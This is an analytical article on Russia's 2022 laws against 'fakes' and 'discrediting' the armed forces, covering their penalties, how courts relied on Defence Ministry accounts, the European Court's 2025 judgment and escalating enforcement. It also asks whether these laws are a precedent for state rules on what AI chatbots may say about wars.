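# Russia's 2022 "fakes" laws as a precedent for state rules on what AI systems may say about wars

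## What did Russia make it an offence to say about its armed forces?

Russia's "fakes" laws created criminal and administrative offences for what people and organisations say about the Russian armed forces. Parliament passed them on 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The laws prohibit presenting "knowingly false information" about the army as reliable reports. They also prohibit "discrediting" the use of the army, which a person can do without stating any fact. Penalties range from a fine of 30,000 roubles (about 300 euros) to fifteen years in prison.

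Parliament wrote these laws with people and news media in mind. Governments now also regulate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may tell their users, and users ask those systems about wars. This raises the question of whether the Russian offences are a precedent for such rules, and in what sense.

### One working day

The authorities made official sources their standard of truth before parliament met. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, told the media to take information about the "special military operation" (the government's name for the war) only from official Russian sources. It said only those sources had reliable and up-to-date information. The notice appears in *Case of Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights judgment on complaints from journalists, media companies and private citizens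 whom Russia had punished for what they said about the war.

The laws passed quickly largely because of a procedural shortcut. A bill needs three readings in the State Duma, the lower house. On 2 March Vasily Piskaryov, chair of the Duma's security committee, told reporters that the new crimes would be added as amendments to a bill that had already passed its first reading, so the Duma could adopt them promptly, according to Interfax's *Amendments to Criminal Code on liability for fakes on Russian troops*. Two days later the Duma passed the bill unanimously in its second and third readings, the state news agency TASS reported. The upper house approved the text and President Vladimir Putin signed it, all within one working day. Law 31-FZ amended the Code of Administrative Offences, and Law 32-FZ amended the Criminal Code. The package also penalised Russians who call for foreign sanctions against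 their country.

Newsrooms reacted at once. Novaya Gazeta, an independent newspaper whose editor won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, removed its remaining coverage of the fighting on 4 March, before any court could have applied the new articles. Richter recorded in *Criminal liability for "false reports" and "harmful calls" expanded* (2022) that other Russian outlets stopped reporting news and deleted their archived war coverage, while several international media suspended reporting from Russia.

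### Later amendments

Three weeks later, parliament extended the offences to protect Russian state bodies working abroad, through Laws 62-FZ and 63-FZ of 25 March 2022. Garant's digest of new legislation, *Russian assets confiscated in the United States will be compensated* (2022), lists both laws. In *Russian government expands law banning 'fakes'* (2022), Gulnoza Said of the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, urged legislators to drop the change, arguing that Russians deserve to know what their agencies and army are doing in Ukraine.

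Russia next extended the protection to irregular fighters, covering volunteers, volunteer units and organisations that carry out tasks for the armed forces. The Moscow Times' *Duma Votes to Expand Russia's Military Discreditation Law* (2023) names the Wagner Group, a private military company, among the intended beneficiaries. On 1 March 2023 deputies unexpectedly attached the amendments to two largely unrelated bills that were already due for a vote, as they had done a year before. The Duma voted for them the next day, and Putin signed them on 18 March (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin signs law that can land people in prison*, 2023). Parliament amended both criminal articles again later that year, according to Lopashenko's *The Main Results of the Criminal Legislation Reform in 2023* (2024), which counts two amendments to each in 2023. The current wording also covers those who help the National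 Guard, an internal security force.

A law of February 2024 lets the state confiscate property obtained by spreading false information about the army for gain, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law enabling asset seizure for convictions related to desertion* (2024). In April 2025 parliament extended confiscation to discrediting the army for gain and widened the criminal offence. Until then, discrediting was normally a crime only if the speaker had already been fined for it within the past year. Lopashenko (2026), in *Alarming Results of the Criminal Legislation Reform in 2025*, explains that a person who discredits the army for gain or for hire now faces a criminal charge straight away, and that the criminal code classes the act as a grave crime. The human-rights monitor OVD-Info warns in *How Not to Go to Prison for "Discrediting" and "Fakes" in 2025* (2025) that investigators could treat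 an author's fee for an article as gain.

### The wording and the penalties

Article 207.3 of Russia's Criminal Code prohibits "public dissemination of knowingly false information, presented as reliable reports" about the use of the armed forces. Article 20.3.3 of the Code of Administrative Offences prohibits public actions "aimed at discrediting" that use, including calls to obstruct it. Article 280.3 of the Criminal Code makes repeating this offence a crime. Officials also used Article 13.15(9) of the administrative code, an older, general offence of spreading false news, against war reporting.

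| Offence | Act | Mental element | Who is liable | First penalty | Aggravated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 207.3, Criminal Code | Publicly spreading false information, presented as reliable reports, about the armed forces; since 2022–23 also about state bodies abroad and volunteer formations | Knowledge that the information is false | Individuals, foreigners included | Fine of 700,000 to 1.5 million roubles, or prison: up to 3 years as enacted, up to 5 now | Fine of 3 to 5 million roubles or 5 to 10 years for misuse of office, group action, fabricated evidence, gain or hatred; 10 to 15 years for grave consequences |
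| Article 280.3, Criminal Code | Discrediting the same bodies within a year of a penalty under Article 20.3.3 | Intent to discredit | Individuals | Fine from 100,000 roubles, or up to 3 years in prison | Up to 5 years as enacted, up to 7 now, if the act led to harm or disorder or, since April 2025, if the motive was gain or hire |
| Article 20.3.3, administrative code | Public actions aimed at discrediting the same bodies, including calls to obstruct their work | Aim of discrediting | Individuals, officials, companies | Fine, unchanged since 2022: individuals 30,000 to 50,000 roubles; officials 100,000 to 200,000; companies 300,000 to 500,000 | Higher fines (individuals 50,000 to 100,000 roubles) for calls to unauthorised protests or a risk of harm |
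| Article 13.15(9), administrative code | Spreading false information of public significance in the media or online, with a risk to life, health, property, public order or infrastructure | Knowledge that the information is false | Individuals, officials, companies | Fine: individuals 30,000 to 100,000 roubles; officials 60,000 to 200,000; companies 200,000 to 500,000 | None in this paragraph |

Published accounts disagree about several of these figures. The European Court gives the basic maximum under Article 207.3 "as introduced on 4 March 2022" as five years, which looks like a mistake. TASS reported three years on the day of the vote. Richter also gives three, as does Mitchell's English translation of the text in *Russia's "Fake News" Law*. The maximum rose to five years with the amendments of March 2023, which Interfax set out at the time. *War censorship laws*, a survey by the European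 Union's asylum agency (EUAA) that cites the code in force in autumn 2025, still gives five. The increase also moved the basic offence from minor to medium gravity under Russian law.

TASS, Richter and Interfax give the sentence for an offence with grave consequences as ten to fifteen years, while Mitchell's translation gives five to fifteen. The ten-year minimum is almost certainly right, since Mitchell says the text is a quick translation and claims no Russian legal qualification. The fifteen-year term made headlines around the world, but as of early 2025 OVD-Info knew of no case in which the authorities had applied that part of the article.

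Sources differ on the current maximum sentence for a repeat offence of discrediting without aggravating circumstances. OVD-Info gives three years. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's State Duma increases punishments for 'discrediting' Russian military* reported five when the 2023 amendments passed, and the EUAA gives seven without separating the basic offence from the aggravated one. OVD-Info's figure is safer to use because it is later than the newspaper's and comes from an organisation that handles such cases.

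To convict under Article 13.15(9) of the administrative code, a court has to find that the false report created a risk of harm. Article 207.3 of the criminal code has no such condition, so a prosecutor need not show that the statement endangered anyone, or even that anyone believed it. Russian criminal law applies only to people, so the authorities must use the administrative code to penalise a company. In 2022 a Moscow court imposed fines of 300,000 to 350,000 roubles on Novaya Gazeta under Article 13.15(9) for texts that included an editorial calling the invasion a war and a reporter's first-hand account of shelling in Kherson. A separate provision, Article 13.41, penalises platforms that fail to remove banned content.

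On paper, Article 207.3 applies to citizens of any country. Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the Duma's information committee, said on the day of the vote that this was because the acts are directed against Russia, TASS reported in *Punishment for fakes about Russian Armed Forces actions applies to foreigners*.

*Criminal Responsibility for the Dissemination of Discrediting Materials Concerning the Armed Forces*, a study of early Russian judgments, treats a statement as public if it has an audience of at least two people, in any medium from conversation to print. It draws on Supreme Court guidance about false reports on Covid-19, under which a speech at a meeting or a poster on a wall can count as public.

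Both the "false information" and the "discrediting" articles describe the army as acting to protect Russia's interests and citizens and to maintain "international peace and security". In practice this wording has broadened the offences, although read literally it might limit them to peaceful deployments. A speaker who calls the invasion an act of aggression contradicts the description of the army's purpose that parliament wrote into the offence.

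### False facts and negative opinions

On paper, the two kinds of offence differ in whether they cover statements of fact or opinions. *Criminal Responsibility* reproduces two examples from guidelines that the Justice Ministry prepared in June 2022 for the experts who analyse statements in these cases. The guidelines class a sentence saying that an army battalion invaded a city and carried out certain acts there as a statement of fact, which falls under Article 207.3. They class "I disagree with what is happening in city N" as a negative opinion, which falls under discrediting.

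For a suspected false report, the expert examines whether the speaker presented the information as statements about facts and events. If so, investigators can then ask whether it is true. For suspected discrediting, the expert examines whether the text discredits the use of the armed forces, discredits the work of state bodies, or urges people to obstruct the army. This test does not depend on whether the text is true. The guidelines also use the word "fake", which does not appear in the legislation.

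A defendant under Article 207.3 can in principle argue that the statement was true or that they believed it, although OVD-Info reports that in practice courts treat whatever departs from official accounts as knowingly false. Neither defence is available under Article 20.3.3, which bans "discrediting" the armed forces. Neither the administrative nor the criminal code defines "discrediting", as OVD-Info points out, so defendants have no list of elements to contest. ARTICLE 19 (2023), a free-expression organisation, argued in a brief to Russia's Constitutional Court that the ban covers, in general terms, any form of criticism of the use of the armed forces. The European Court's case file supports this reading, since it includes a woman who was fined for holding a sign with a white dove and the words "I stand for peace".

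The boundary between discrediting the armed forces and spreading false information about them is also unclear. OVD-Info finds that the authorities may treat a statement about an event as discrediting if they dislike its purpose, whether or not the event happened, and that nobody can say in advance which statements will bring a fine and which a criminal case. Two women who staged similar protests in supermarkets faced different charges. In March 2022 the artist Aleksandra Skochilenko replaced five price tags in a St Petersburg shop with look-alikes. One stated that the Russian army had bombed an art school in Mariupol where four hundred people were sheltering, and another that Putin had lied on television for twenty years. Prosecutors charged her with spreading false information out of political hatred, and a court sentenced her to seven years. Another woman, whose surname the European Court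 gives as Derisheva, put similar messages on price tags. Her case went through the administrative courts as discrediting, for which the usual penalty is a fine.

The wording of the tags may have differed in ways the judgment does not record, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to believe that the difference between fact and opinion fully explains why one case ended in a fine and the other in a seven-year sentence. An expert can use the Justice Ministry's distinction to label a sentence as fact or opinion, but most protest mixes the two, and the investigator chooses which article to apply.

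### Why the comparison with AI arises

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, writes text in answer to a request. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns statistical patterns in how words follow one another. When a user types a question, the program calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question asked twice can produce different answers. Slightly rewording the question can also change the answer.

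A provider is the company that develops a model or offers it to the public. It influences the model's output (the text generated for one request) through training and through standing instructions that accompany every conversation. It can train the model to decline certain questions, which engineers call a refusal, or add an output filter, which is separate software that checks an answer and blocks or replaces it. An editor worried about Article 207.3 can delete a sentence before publication, but no person reads a model's answer before the user does. The provider can make such a sentence less likely and try to catch it automatically, across millions of conversations it has not seen.

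The Russian wording is hard to apply to AI systems because "knowingly false" and "aimed at discrediting" presuppose a speaker with knowledge and aims. People have gone to prison for saying that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, but when a chatbot tells a user the same thing, no human has composed the statement. A government that wants to control such answers could stretch the existing offences to fit or write new rules for providers. In either case, Russia's experience since 2022 is an obvious precedent for both supporters and opponents of such rules to study.

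Whether that experience is a "precedent" depends on which of three meanings is intended. Lawyers use the word for an earlier decision that a later court has to follow, and no court outside Russia has to follow a Russian statute or judgment. The nearest thing to an international authority is a February 2025 ruling in which the European Court held that Russia's punishments under these laws had violated freedom of expression.

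A precedent can also be a template whose wording or design other lawmakers copy, even if they have no legal link to the original and do not admire it. A legislature could borrow the idea that official accounts define what is true, or penalties that rise with each repetition, without mentioning Russia. Finding out whether this has happened requires comparing the rules themselves, though a resemblance alone does not prove borrowing.

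In the third sense, a precedent is evidence of how a certain kind of state rule affected people's speech. Russia offers plenty of this evidence, with several years of prosecutions, fines and closed newsrooms. But it concerns people who were afraid of prison. A language model has no such fear, so the evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the provider, its staff and its revenue are exposed to the same pressure.

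## How did Russian courts decide that a statement about the war was false or discrediting?

In cases under Article 207.3, Russian courts used the official account of the war to decide whether a statement was false and whether the speaker knew it was false. Discrediting cases don't require proof that a statement was false, but courts still compared statements with that account.

### Recording the statement

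Most cases start online. Officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and police anti-extremism units search social media for suspect posts, according to Meduza's *Holding people liable for stating the facts*. Members of the public also report suspected offences. A 75-year-old shopper reported Aleksandra Skochilenko's price tags, and schoolchildren gave police a recording of their teacher.

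Even a private conversation can count as public. Sergei Klokov, a driver for the Moscow police, talked about Russian losses and civilian deaths on a phone that investigators had been tapping for months. His lawyer explained in OVD-Info's *Knowingly false* (2022), a study of the law's first three months, that investigators treated three calls to different people in one day as public dissemination.

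Investigators then commission a linguistic analysis. Stanislav Seleznev of the Net Freedoms Project, which defends people in these cases, told journalists for Meduza's *Not a job for linguists* (2022) that judges insist on one. Alexander Verkhovsky of the SOVA research centre told the same journalists that linguists are not competent to judge whether a statement is true, but the Justice Ministry's guidelines are not law and investigators do not always follow them.

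### The Defence Ministry as the standard of truth

Sergey Kiriukhin, an investigator in the Lipetsk region, said on his agency's website that any public statement about the army's activities "that is not confirmed by the Ministry of Defense" or another official source can count as knowingly false, OVD-Info reported. Pavel Chikov, head of the human-rights group Agora, told Meduza that investigators had taken this approach from the 2020 offence of spreading false information about Covid-19. In those cases they treated whatever contradicted the public-health agency as fake.

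The comparison could be very simple, as in the case of Vladimir Kara-Murza, an opposition politician and journalist. In March 2022 he told members of Arizona's House of Representatives that Russian forces were bombing homes, maternity wards, hospitals and schools, that they were using cluster munitions, and that Russia had unleashed a war of aggression. The Moscow City Court found this false by citing a document that prosecutors had obtained from the General Staff, the army's high command. According to the document, "Russia was not at war with Ukraine" and its troops had used no prohibited means or methods of warfare, such as cluster munitions against civilians.

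In April 2023, after a closed trial, the court sentenced Kara-Murza to 25 years. The sentence also covered treason and involvement with an "undesirable" organisation, so it does not show what term he would have received for the Arizona speech alone. The evidence that the speech was false was a document from the institution he had accused. As quoted by the European Court of Human Rights, the document was a general denial that did not discuss any particular strike.

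Much of what outsiders know about these trials comes from defence lawyers and from media that the Russian authorities have banned or driven abroad. Two rulings by Russia's Supreme Court are useful because the judges themselves describe and approve the method the courts used.

The first case concerned Igor Orlovsky, who wrote on the social network VKontakte in spring 2022 that Russian forces were destroying Ukrainian cities, killing civilians and taking children away. His lawyers complained that the lower courts had refused to admit two United Nations reports that supported these statements. The judges did not discuss the reports. They held that the trial court had "correctly proceeded" from the official sources in the case file, according to the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Cassation Ruling* (2024).

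The second case was against Nikita Chernichkin, who had admitted guilt and apologised. The evidence against him included a Defence Ministry message denying reports that the army had been involved in looting, killing civilians and shelling non-military buildings. His lawyer offered an appeal judgment from another case which, he said, recorded crimes by individual Russian servicemen in the war zone. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *Cassation Ruling* (2025) upheld the refusal to admit it, on the ground that it contained nothing the court needed to establish. That reasoning is weak, because if any of those crimes were against civilians, a Russian court had already contradicted the ministry's denial.

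In both cases the ministry had denied something. The applicants to the European Court argued that Russian courts also treated a statement as "fake" if the ministry had never mentioned the event. The European Court made a narrower finding, that the authorities automatically classed as fake whatever contradicted official accounts. Still, Kiriukhin's description supports the applicants, since a ministry that has never mentioned an event has not confirmed it either.

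The difference matters because silence, unlike a denial from even a biased source, is no evidence that a report is false. Under the wider rule, an accurate report would count as false until the ministry announced the event. Isabella Yevloeva, a journalist from Ingushetia whom investigators charged over her posts about the war, told OVD-Info that her outlet had the names of twelve local soldiers killed in action when official media had reported four.

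Igor Korotkov, an activist whom a court in Adygea fined for "fakes", argued in his appeal that no statute makes Defence Ministry information binding on a court, so the court should have checked it like any other evidence. According to DOSH's *In Adygea, a local activist was sentenced to a fine*, he also complained that nobody had questioned ministry officials or studied the briefings on which the prosecution relied.

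### How courts inferred that the speaker knew

Meduza noted that the prosecutor's office itself has said that a person who is honestly mistaken about the information does not commit the offence. Seleznev told OVD-Info that to prove knowledge properly, investigators would have to show that the speaker was sure the information was false and spread it to mislead.

Chikov said investigators sought confessions. They first persuaded the suspect to admit making the statement, which few people denied. Then they offered the suspect a voluntary confession to sign, which also included the words "knowingly" and "falsely", and called a lawyer only afterwards. Where there was no confession, Chikov said, investigators treated sharing the information as proof that the person knew it was false.

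The Supreme Court approved a somewhat fuller version of this inference in Orlovsky's case. He said he had believed his sources. The judges replied that the state had published its account of the operation promptly and openly, and that as a Russian citizen of his age and education, he understood that he was spreading false information. They added that he had continued even after other users warned him that officials had refuted his claims and that he could be prosecuted.

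The warnings are the strongest part of this reasoning, because they show that Orlovsky had reason to check. But the reasoning as a whole proves only that he knew what the government said. A person can know that the Defence Ministry denies a massacre and still believe, because of other reports, that it happened. The courts' inference holds only if the person already accepts the ministry as the authority on the truth, and people who criticise the war generally do not. An inference from citizenship, age and schooling also has no obvious counterpart for a language model.

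Investigators sometimes brought charges even when a suspect's own words showed that he did not know the statement was false. On the evening of 4 March 2022, a seventeen-year-old in Novosibirsk reposted a Ukrainian official's claim that Chechen fighters had seized nuclear sites and killed safety staff, and added that he hoped the official was lying. According to Meduza, investigators still charged him with spreading information he knew to be false. Chikov said the authorities had dropped proceedings in earlier administrative cases over Covid-19 "fakes" for lack of proof of knowledge, so the requirement had previously had some effect.

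Judges have occasionally been lenient. In the best-documented instance, a military appeal court in 2025 replaced the five-and-a-half-year sentence of a serviceman, Seferbeg Gadzhiev, with a fine of 2.5 million roubles. The court did so because his remarks were "domestic" and he had not imposed his opinion on anyone, according to The New Times' *A participant in the war in Ukraine received 5.5 years* (2025). Its reasons did not concern whether the remarks were true or whether he believed them. Courts still sentenced 67 people for military "fakes" in 2024 and 45 in the first half of 2025, according to The New Times' *In Russia, a soldier was accused of military 'fakes' for 'defeatist talks'* (2025).

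### Skochilenko's price tags

The prosecution of Skochilenko, who was sentenced to seven years in prison over five price tags, is the best-documented example of the whole method. Two academics from St Petersburg State University, Anastasia Grishanina and Olga Safonova, analysed the wording of the tags for the investigator and also judged whether the messages were true. Meduza published the main points of their reasoning.

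The experts called the message about the bombed art school in Mariupol false because official sources had not verified it and because, they said, the army treats civilians "exceptionally humanely". They cited an official meeting held on 29 July, four months after the protest, for the second reason. A general statement about how an army behaves cannot show whether it hit a particular building. The experts also cited an anonymous Telegram channel called "War against Fakes".

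Another tag gave the number of Russian soldiers killed in the first three days as 4,300. The experts compared this with the Defence Ministry's figure of 1,351 dead as of 25 March. These two figures do conflict, and it is quite possible that Skochilenko's was wrong, since early casualty estimates in any war are unreliable. But the experts had no independent evidence for the ministry's figure either.

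In the third example, the experts contradicted one of the ministry reports that they treated as the truth. A tag stated that Russia was sending conscripts to Ukraine. At a briefing on 9 March, the ministry had admitted that conscripts had taken part and said that Ukrainian forces had captured some of them. The experts wrote that all of the conscripts had returned to Russia by the time of the protest.

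Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Price tags of war* (2023) reports that Safonova admitted at the trial that she was not a qualified linguist and could not say whether Skochilenko's words were "deliberately false". The defence then read out the articles from which Skochilenko had learned about the war. They came from foreign and independent media such as the BBC, but also from Interfax and the state agency TASS. A prosecutor asked Skochilenko whether she had sent inquiries to official bodies, such as the Defence Ministry, to verify what she wrote.

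Skochilenko's lawyer had written to the ministry to ask how many Russian servicemen and Ukrainian civilians had died. It replied that the number of Russian dead was a state secret and that it had no reliable information on Ukrainian deaths, so a citizen who followed the prosecutor's advice would have learned neither number. In November 2023 the court convicted Skochilenko as charged, and so accepted that she had known her messages were false.

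### Discrediting without a factual claim

A court could find a statement discrediting without comparing it with the facts. In one example from the European Court's case file, a court fined a man named Kallas for putting a row of asterisks on the rear window of his car. The asterisks matched the layout of the letters in "Нет войне" ("No to war").

Kallas's row of asterisks made no claim that could be true or false. To convict, the court had to read the asterisks as the slogan and then treat the slogan as an attack on the army. Russian courts reasoned that the word "war" itself damaged the army's reputation, because the official term was "special military operation". The prosecution did not have to prove a false statement, but the official account still determined the outcome, because the approved name for the war came from it and the asterisks were read as a departure from that name.

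Alisa Klimentova, who wrote "Нет в\*\*\*е" on a road in Tyumen, at first persuaded a court that she had meant "No to vobla", a salted fish. Police appealed, the regional court sent the case back, and she was fined, according to The Insider's *Russia's Constitutional Court claims invasion of Ukraine justifies anti-constitutional legislation*. Her explanation was surely a joke, and most passers-by would have understood the message, but to penalise her the authorities had to supply the forbidden word, "war", themselves.

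Judges also used the discrediting article for factual claims. OVD-Info read 900 decisions under it and found about 100 in which the judge cited the unreliability of the information, as if the charge were spreading fakes. A study from a branch of Russia's presidential academy, a state institution that trains civil servants, addressed the problems caused by such broad readings (Chushenko, 2023, *On Law-Enforcement Practice in Cases of Discrediting the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation*).

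### The European Court's judgment

In February 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from Novaya Gazeta, the television channel Dozhd, Kara-Murza, Skochilenko, Kallas and many others. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on speech must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and be necessary in a democratic society.

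The Court had "serious doubts" that the restrictions met the first requirement. The applicants had argued that "discrediting" and "knowingly false information" were too unclear for people to know what they could say. The judges did not decide the point because they found the restrictions unnecessary in any case. However, they ruled that the convictions of two applicants by courts in occupied Crimea had no lawful basis.

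The judges were also not convinced that the restrictions genuinely served national security. Russian authorities had not tried to show how any particular statement had harmed or threatened it, and had treated departure from the official narrative as enough. The judges found it hard to see how pacifist slogans or independent reporting could pose a real threat.

The European Court criticised the Russian courts' method of proof when it considered whether the restrictions were necessary. It found that in cases about civilian deaths and alleged war crimes, they had not tried to assess whether the information was accurate or whether the defendant had shared it in good faith, and had "relied exclusively on official denials". The European Court could reach this conclusion without deciding for itself how many people had died in Mariupol. It also criticised the punishment of people for posts that predated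 the law.

The most debatable part of the ruling concerns Dmytro Gordon, a Ukrainian journalist who had said of Russian troops and leaders, "kill them all without mercy". The Court acknowledged that states have wide latitude to punish calls to violence, but it still found a violation because the Russian courts had not considered that Gordon was a Ukrainian speaking while Russia was shelling his country's cities. This criticism of the Russian courts seems right, but it leaves open whether a court that considered those circumstances could have punished his words.

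Russia took no part in the proceedings. It had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, on 16 March 2022, and the Convention bound it only until 16 September that year. The Court could still judge events before that date. Kara-Murza, Skochilenko and the five others facing criminal charges were convicted later, so in their cases the Court relied on earlier measures such as arrest, detention and frozen bank accounts. Because Russia was absent, nobody argued the government's case. The closest thing to a reasoned defence of the laws comes from Russia's own Constitutional Court.

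### The Constitutional Court's defence of the ban

On 30 May 2023 the Constitutional Court issued thirteen largely identical decisions refusing to admit complaints against Article 20.3.3. Ten more complaints were still pending when the Court published the decisions in June, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's Constitutional Court refuses to abolish 'discreditation of Russian military' law* (2023). The complainants had argued that the article violated free expression and discriminated by opinion, because it penalised only criticism of the army. Richter set out the Court's reply in *Resolution of the Constitutional Court on the ban on "discrediting the Army"* (2023).

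The judges refused to assess the article in the abstract because parliament had passed it because of the military operation. They had already ruled that Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions was constitutional. From this they concluded that "subjective" and "arbitrary" doubts about whether the state was protecting its citizens and international peace would deny the supremacy of the constitution. They also argued that military action needs public support to succeed, and that critical statements can have a "cumulative effect" that harms soldiers' morale and helps the enemy, even if the critics do not intend this.

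The argument is strongest on morale, because a government at war has a real interest in its soldiers' willingness to fight, and many small acts can together do harm that none of them does alone. But the judges offered no evidence that this was happening, and a defendant cannot disprove an effect that exists only in aggregate. Kallas, for example, could not have shown that his asterisks left morale intact. The argument also applies to accurate reports, which may damage morale more than false ones. It is also hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 20.3.3, which requires actions "aimed at" discrediting the army.

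In its brief to the Constitutional Court, ARTICLE 19 argued that Russia had identified no specific danger that a ban on criticising the army would avert. It cited a case in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that South Korea had likewise failed to specify the threat posed by a politician it had prosecuted for distributing political documents.

The Court's treatment of freedom of belief is weaker still. It held that this freedom does not include committing offences. But the complainants had asked whether parliament could make criticism an offence, and the Court answered that parliament had done so. The lawyer Konstantin Zosin pointed out, in a post that The Insider quoted, that the same reasoning would uphold a law ordering the shooting of everyone who writes with their left hand, because left-handers would keep all their rights and those rights would not include the offence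 of using the left hand.

One passage in the decisions might have narrowed the law. The Court accepted that people may point out shortcomings in the army's work if they rely on "open reliable information" and do not arbitrarily deny the operation's official aims. However, Roskomnadzor had already declared that only official sources were reliable, so on that reading a critic could use only what the state had published. The exception also does not obviously help someone who holds up a picture of a dove and cites no information. The Court added that a seemingly constructive opinion could still be a disguised attempt to discredit the army, and left ordinary courts to decide when it was.

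Lev Shlosberg, a deputy chairman of the liberal Yabloko party, did not benefit from this exception, although he had called for an immediate ceasefire and political talks in an online debate with a historian. Prosecutors charged him with repeated discrediting and, according to Mediazona's *The grain of evil ripens in the granaries of state policy* (2026), attributed to him statements his opponent had made. They added a "fakes" charge for sharing the front page of a British newspaper, which showed a wounded Ukrainian woman and Vladimir Putin under the headline "Her blood… His hands". In August 2026 a court in Pskov sentenced him to eleven years and one month, which included an earlier penalty under the "foreign agent" law.

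## How did rising penalties and the continuing-violation doctrine shape enforcement?

Russia punishes discrediting the army through what OVD-Info calls a "2-step punishment mechanism". The first step is an administrative fine, normally 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for an individual. Anyone who repeats the offence within a year of that penalty faces a criminal charge under Article 280.3, where fines start at 100,000 roubles. Penalties for companies also rise, up to a share of their revenue.

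### From a fine to a criminal charge

Police and judges could apply the first step quickly and in bulk. The human-rights project Avtozak LIVE analysed 4,431 first-instance rulings from the first year, according to Re: Russia's *The Courts as Guardians of The War* (2023). Judges imposed fines in 3,831 of them, totalling 143.7 million roubles, or about 37,500 each. The evidence was usually a police report, which judges rarely questioned, and only 42 of 1,262 appeals succeeded.

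The second step, criminal prosecution, was far from automatic. Avtozak LIVE found 243 people with more than one ruling against them in that first year, and Re: Russia wrote that they now faced criminal charges. It is unlikely that all of them went on trial, because *Fear Statistics. Part 1*, a study of court records by NeMoskva, a news outlet that covers Russia's regions, counts only 227 criminal discrediting cases in total up to December 2025.

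A repeat offence is a crime only if the person has already been penalised when they act again, so someone who posts six times before the first ruling has committed six administrative offences. This happened to Alena Smyshlyayeva, from the town of Rezh in the Urals. The European Court of Human Rights lists six fines of 30,000 roubles each for six posts she made between 9 March and 3 April 2022. She owed 180,000 roubles, well above the minimum criminal fine, although none of the six offences was criminal. A Volgograd resident also received 22 fines for 22 leaflets.

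In 2022, courts fined Vladimir Efimov, who led the Kamchatka branch of the Yabloko party, seven times for discrediting the army and three times for displaying Nazi symbols. The first criminal case against him began in May 2022, and according to NeMoskva, he was the first Russian politician charged under Article 280.3. Criminal cases were still rare. By late May, Pavel Chikov of Agora had counted 2,029 people charged with the administrative offence and at least four with the crime, one of them in Efimov's home city, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Over 2,000 citizens charged for ‘discrediting’ Russian army, human rights group reports* (2022).

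The court fined Efimov 200,000 roubles, a penalty later changed to a six-month suspended sentence, and banned him from publishing online for two years. (The English version of NeMoskva's article omits the word "thousand" from this and several other sums, but the statutory minimum confirms the scale.) In November 2023 investigators opened a second case because Efimov had compared the pro-war singer Shaman to the young Nazi who sings in the film *Cabaret* and posted a clip from it. In April 2025 a court sentenced Efimov, then about 70, to a year and nine months in a penal colony for that post. By then he also had a third conviction, with a two-year sentence, for breaking the publishing ban. The combined term was also two years.

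So Efimov's longest sentence was for violating a restriction imposed with his first conviction. Each penalty added a new rule, which a critic who kept writing could hardly avoid breaking.

Alexander Kamenyuk, an activist from the same city, suffered more from the proceedings than from the sentence. After fines of 40,000 and 50,000 roubles, he faced a criminal case over two reposts. One quoted a Russian diplomat who had resigned over the war, and the other urged mobilised men to refuse to take part in it. He spent time in custody and under house arrest, and said that police had beaten him with a stun gun. The court fined him 450,000 roubles, then cut this to 100,000 because of the time he had already been detained.

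### Charges that skip the first step

Article 207.3, on knowingly false information, has no administrative stage, so one comment can lead straight to a criminal conviction. Evgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human-rights group First Department, said in NeMoskva's *Fear Statistics. Part 2* (2026) that investigators were drawn to the article partly for this reason and partly because they found evidence easier to gather than in discrediting cases.

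In December 2025 a court in Vyborg convicted Mikhail Bezrukikh, a 76-year-old pensioner, for a comment about a drone strike on a block of flats in Odesa. He had written that nine people were dead, including a three-month-old child; the final toll was twelve. The court called his comment false because it did not match the Defence Ministry's information. His sentence, two months of correctional labour with 5% of his pay withheld, probably cost him less than an ordinary fine for discrediting the armed forces. But it was a criminal conviction, and he had received no earlier penalty that might have warned him.

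Penalties under Article 207.3 are heavier for certain alleged motives, including political hatred. *Russian Political Repression and Political Prisoners in 2025* (2026), by the human-rights group Memorial's political-prisoner project, uses official court statistics to show how this worked. In 2022 most convictions were for the basic offence. By 2024 about 80% were for the aggravated one, usually because a linguistic analysis had found signs of political hatred. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, courts imprisoned nobody convicted only of the basic offence, but they imprisoned 93 to 94% of those convicted of the aggravated form. An expert's opinion of a post's tone could therefore matter more than whether its author had offended before.

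Prosecutors can also bypass the first step for discrediting, for example if the act caused damage. In February 2025 someone wrote "I don't want to get used to war" on two fences in St Petersburg. Investigators valued the damage at 10,000 roubles or more and charged Alexander Arsenyev, a Moscow resident, with aggravated discrediting, and a court remanded him in custody. Such cases remain uncommon, with Memorial listing six convictions for aggravated discrediting in the first half of 2025, compared with 33 for the repeat offence.

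### An offence that lasts as long as the post

A continuing violation is an offence that the law treats as ongoing for as long as the unlawful situation lasts. For example, a person who keeps an illegal gun breaks the law every day they keep it, not only on the day they bought it. Russian authorities apply the same reasoning to posts that remain accessible.

Suppose someone posts "No to war" on social media on 24 February 2022. On 4 March parliament makes discrediting the army an offence. In April a police officer finds the post and charges the author. If the offence consists of publishing the words, the author did nothing illegal, because the offence did not exist on 24 February. But if it consists of keeping the words available, the author began committing it on 4 March, merely by not deleting the post, and was still committing it when the officer opened the page.

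Vladimir Dorokhov's case was very similar. On the day of the invasion, he shared a picture with the words "NO TO WAR" and commented that the gates of hell were opening. A court fined him 30,000 roubles, and the Tula Regional Court gave the final decision on 31 May 2022.

The doctrine formally avoids retroactive punishment because the state penalises only what happened after the law took effect, but in practice it makes people liable for things they said when it was legal to say them. A court fined Zhanna Shlosberg, from Pskov, for discrediting the military with pictures, including one of her in a Ukrainian embroidered shirt with a "No to war" sign. She had posted that picture on 26 January 2022, four weeks before the full-scale invasion began.

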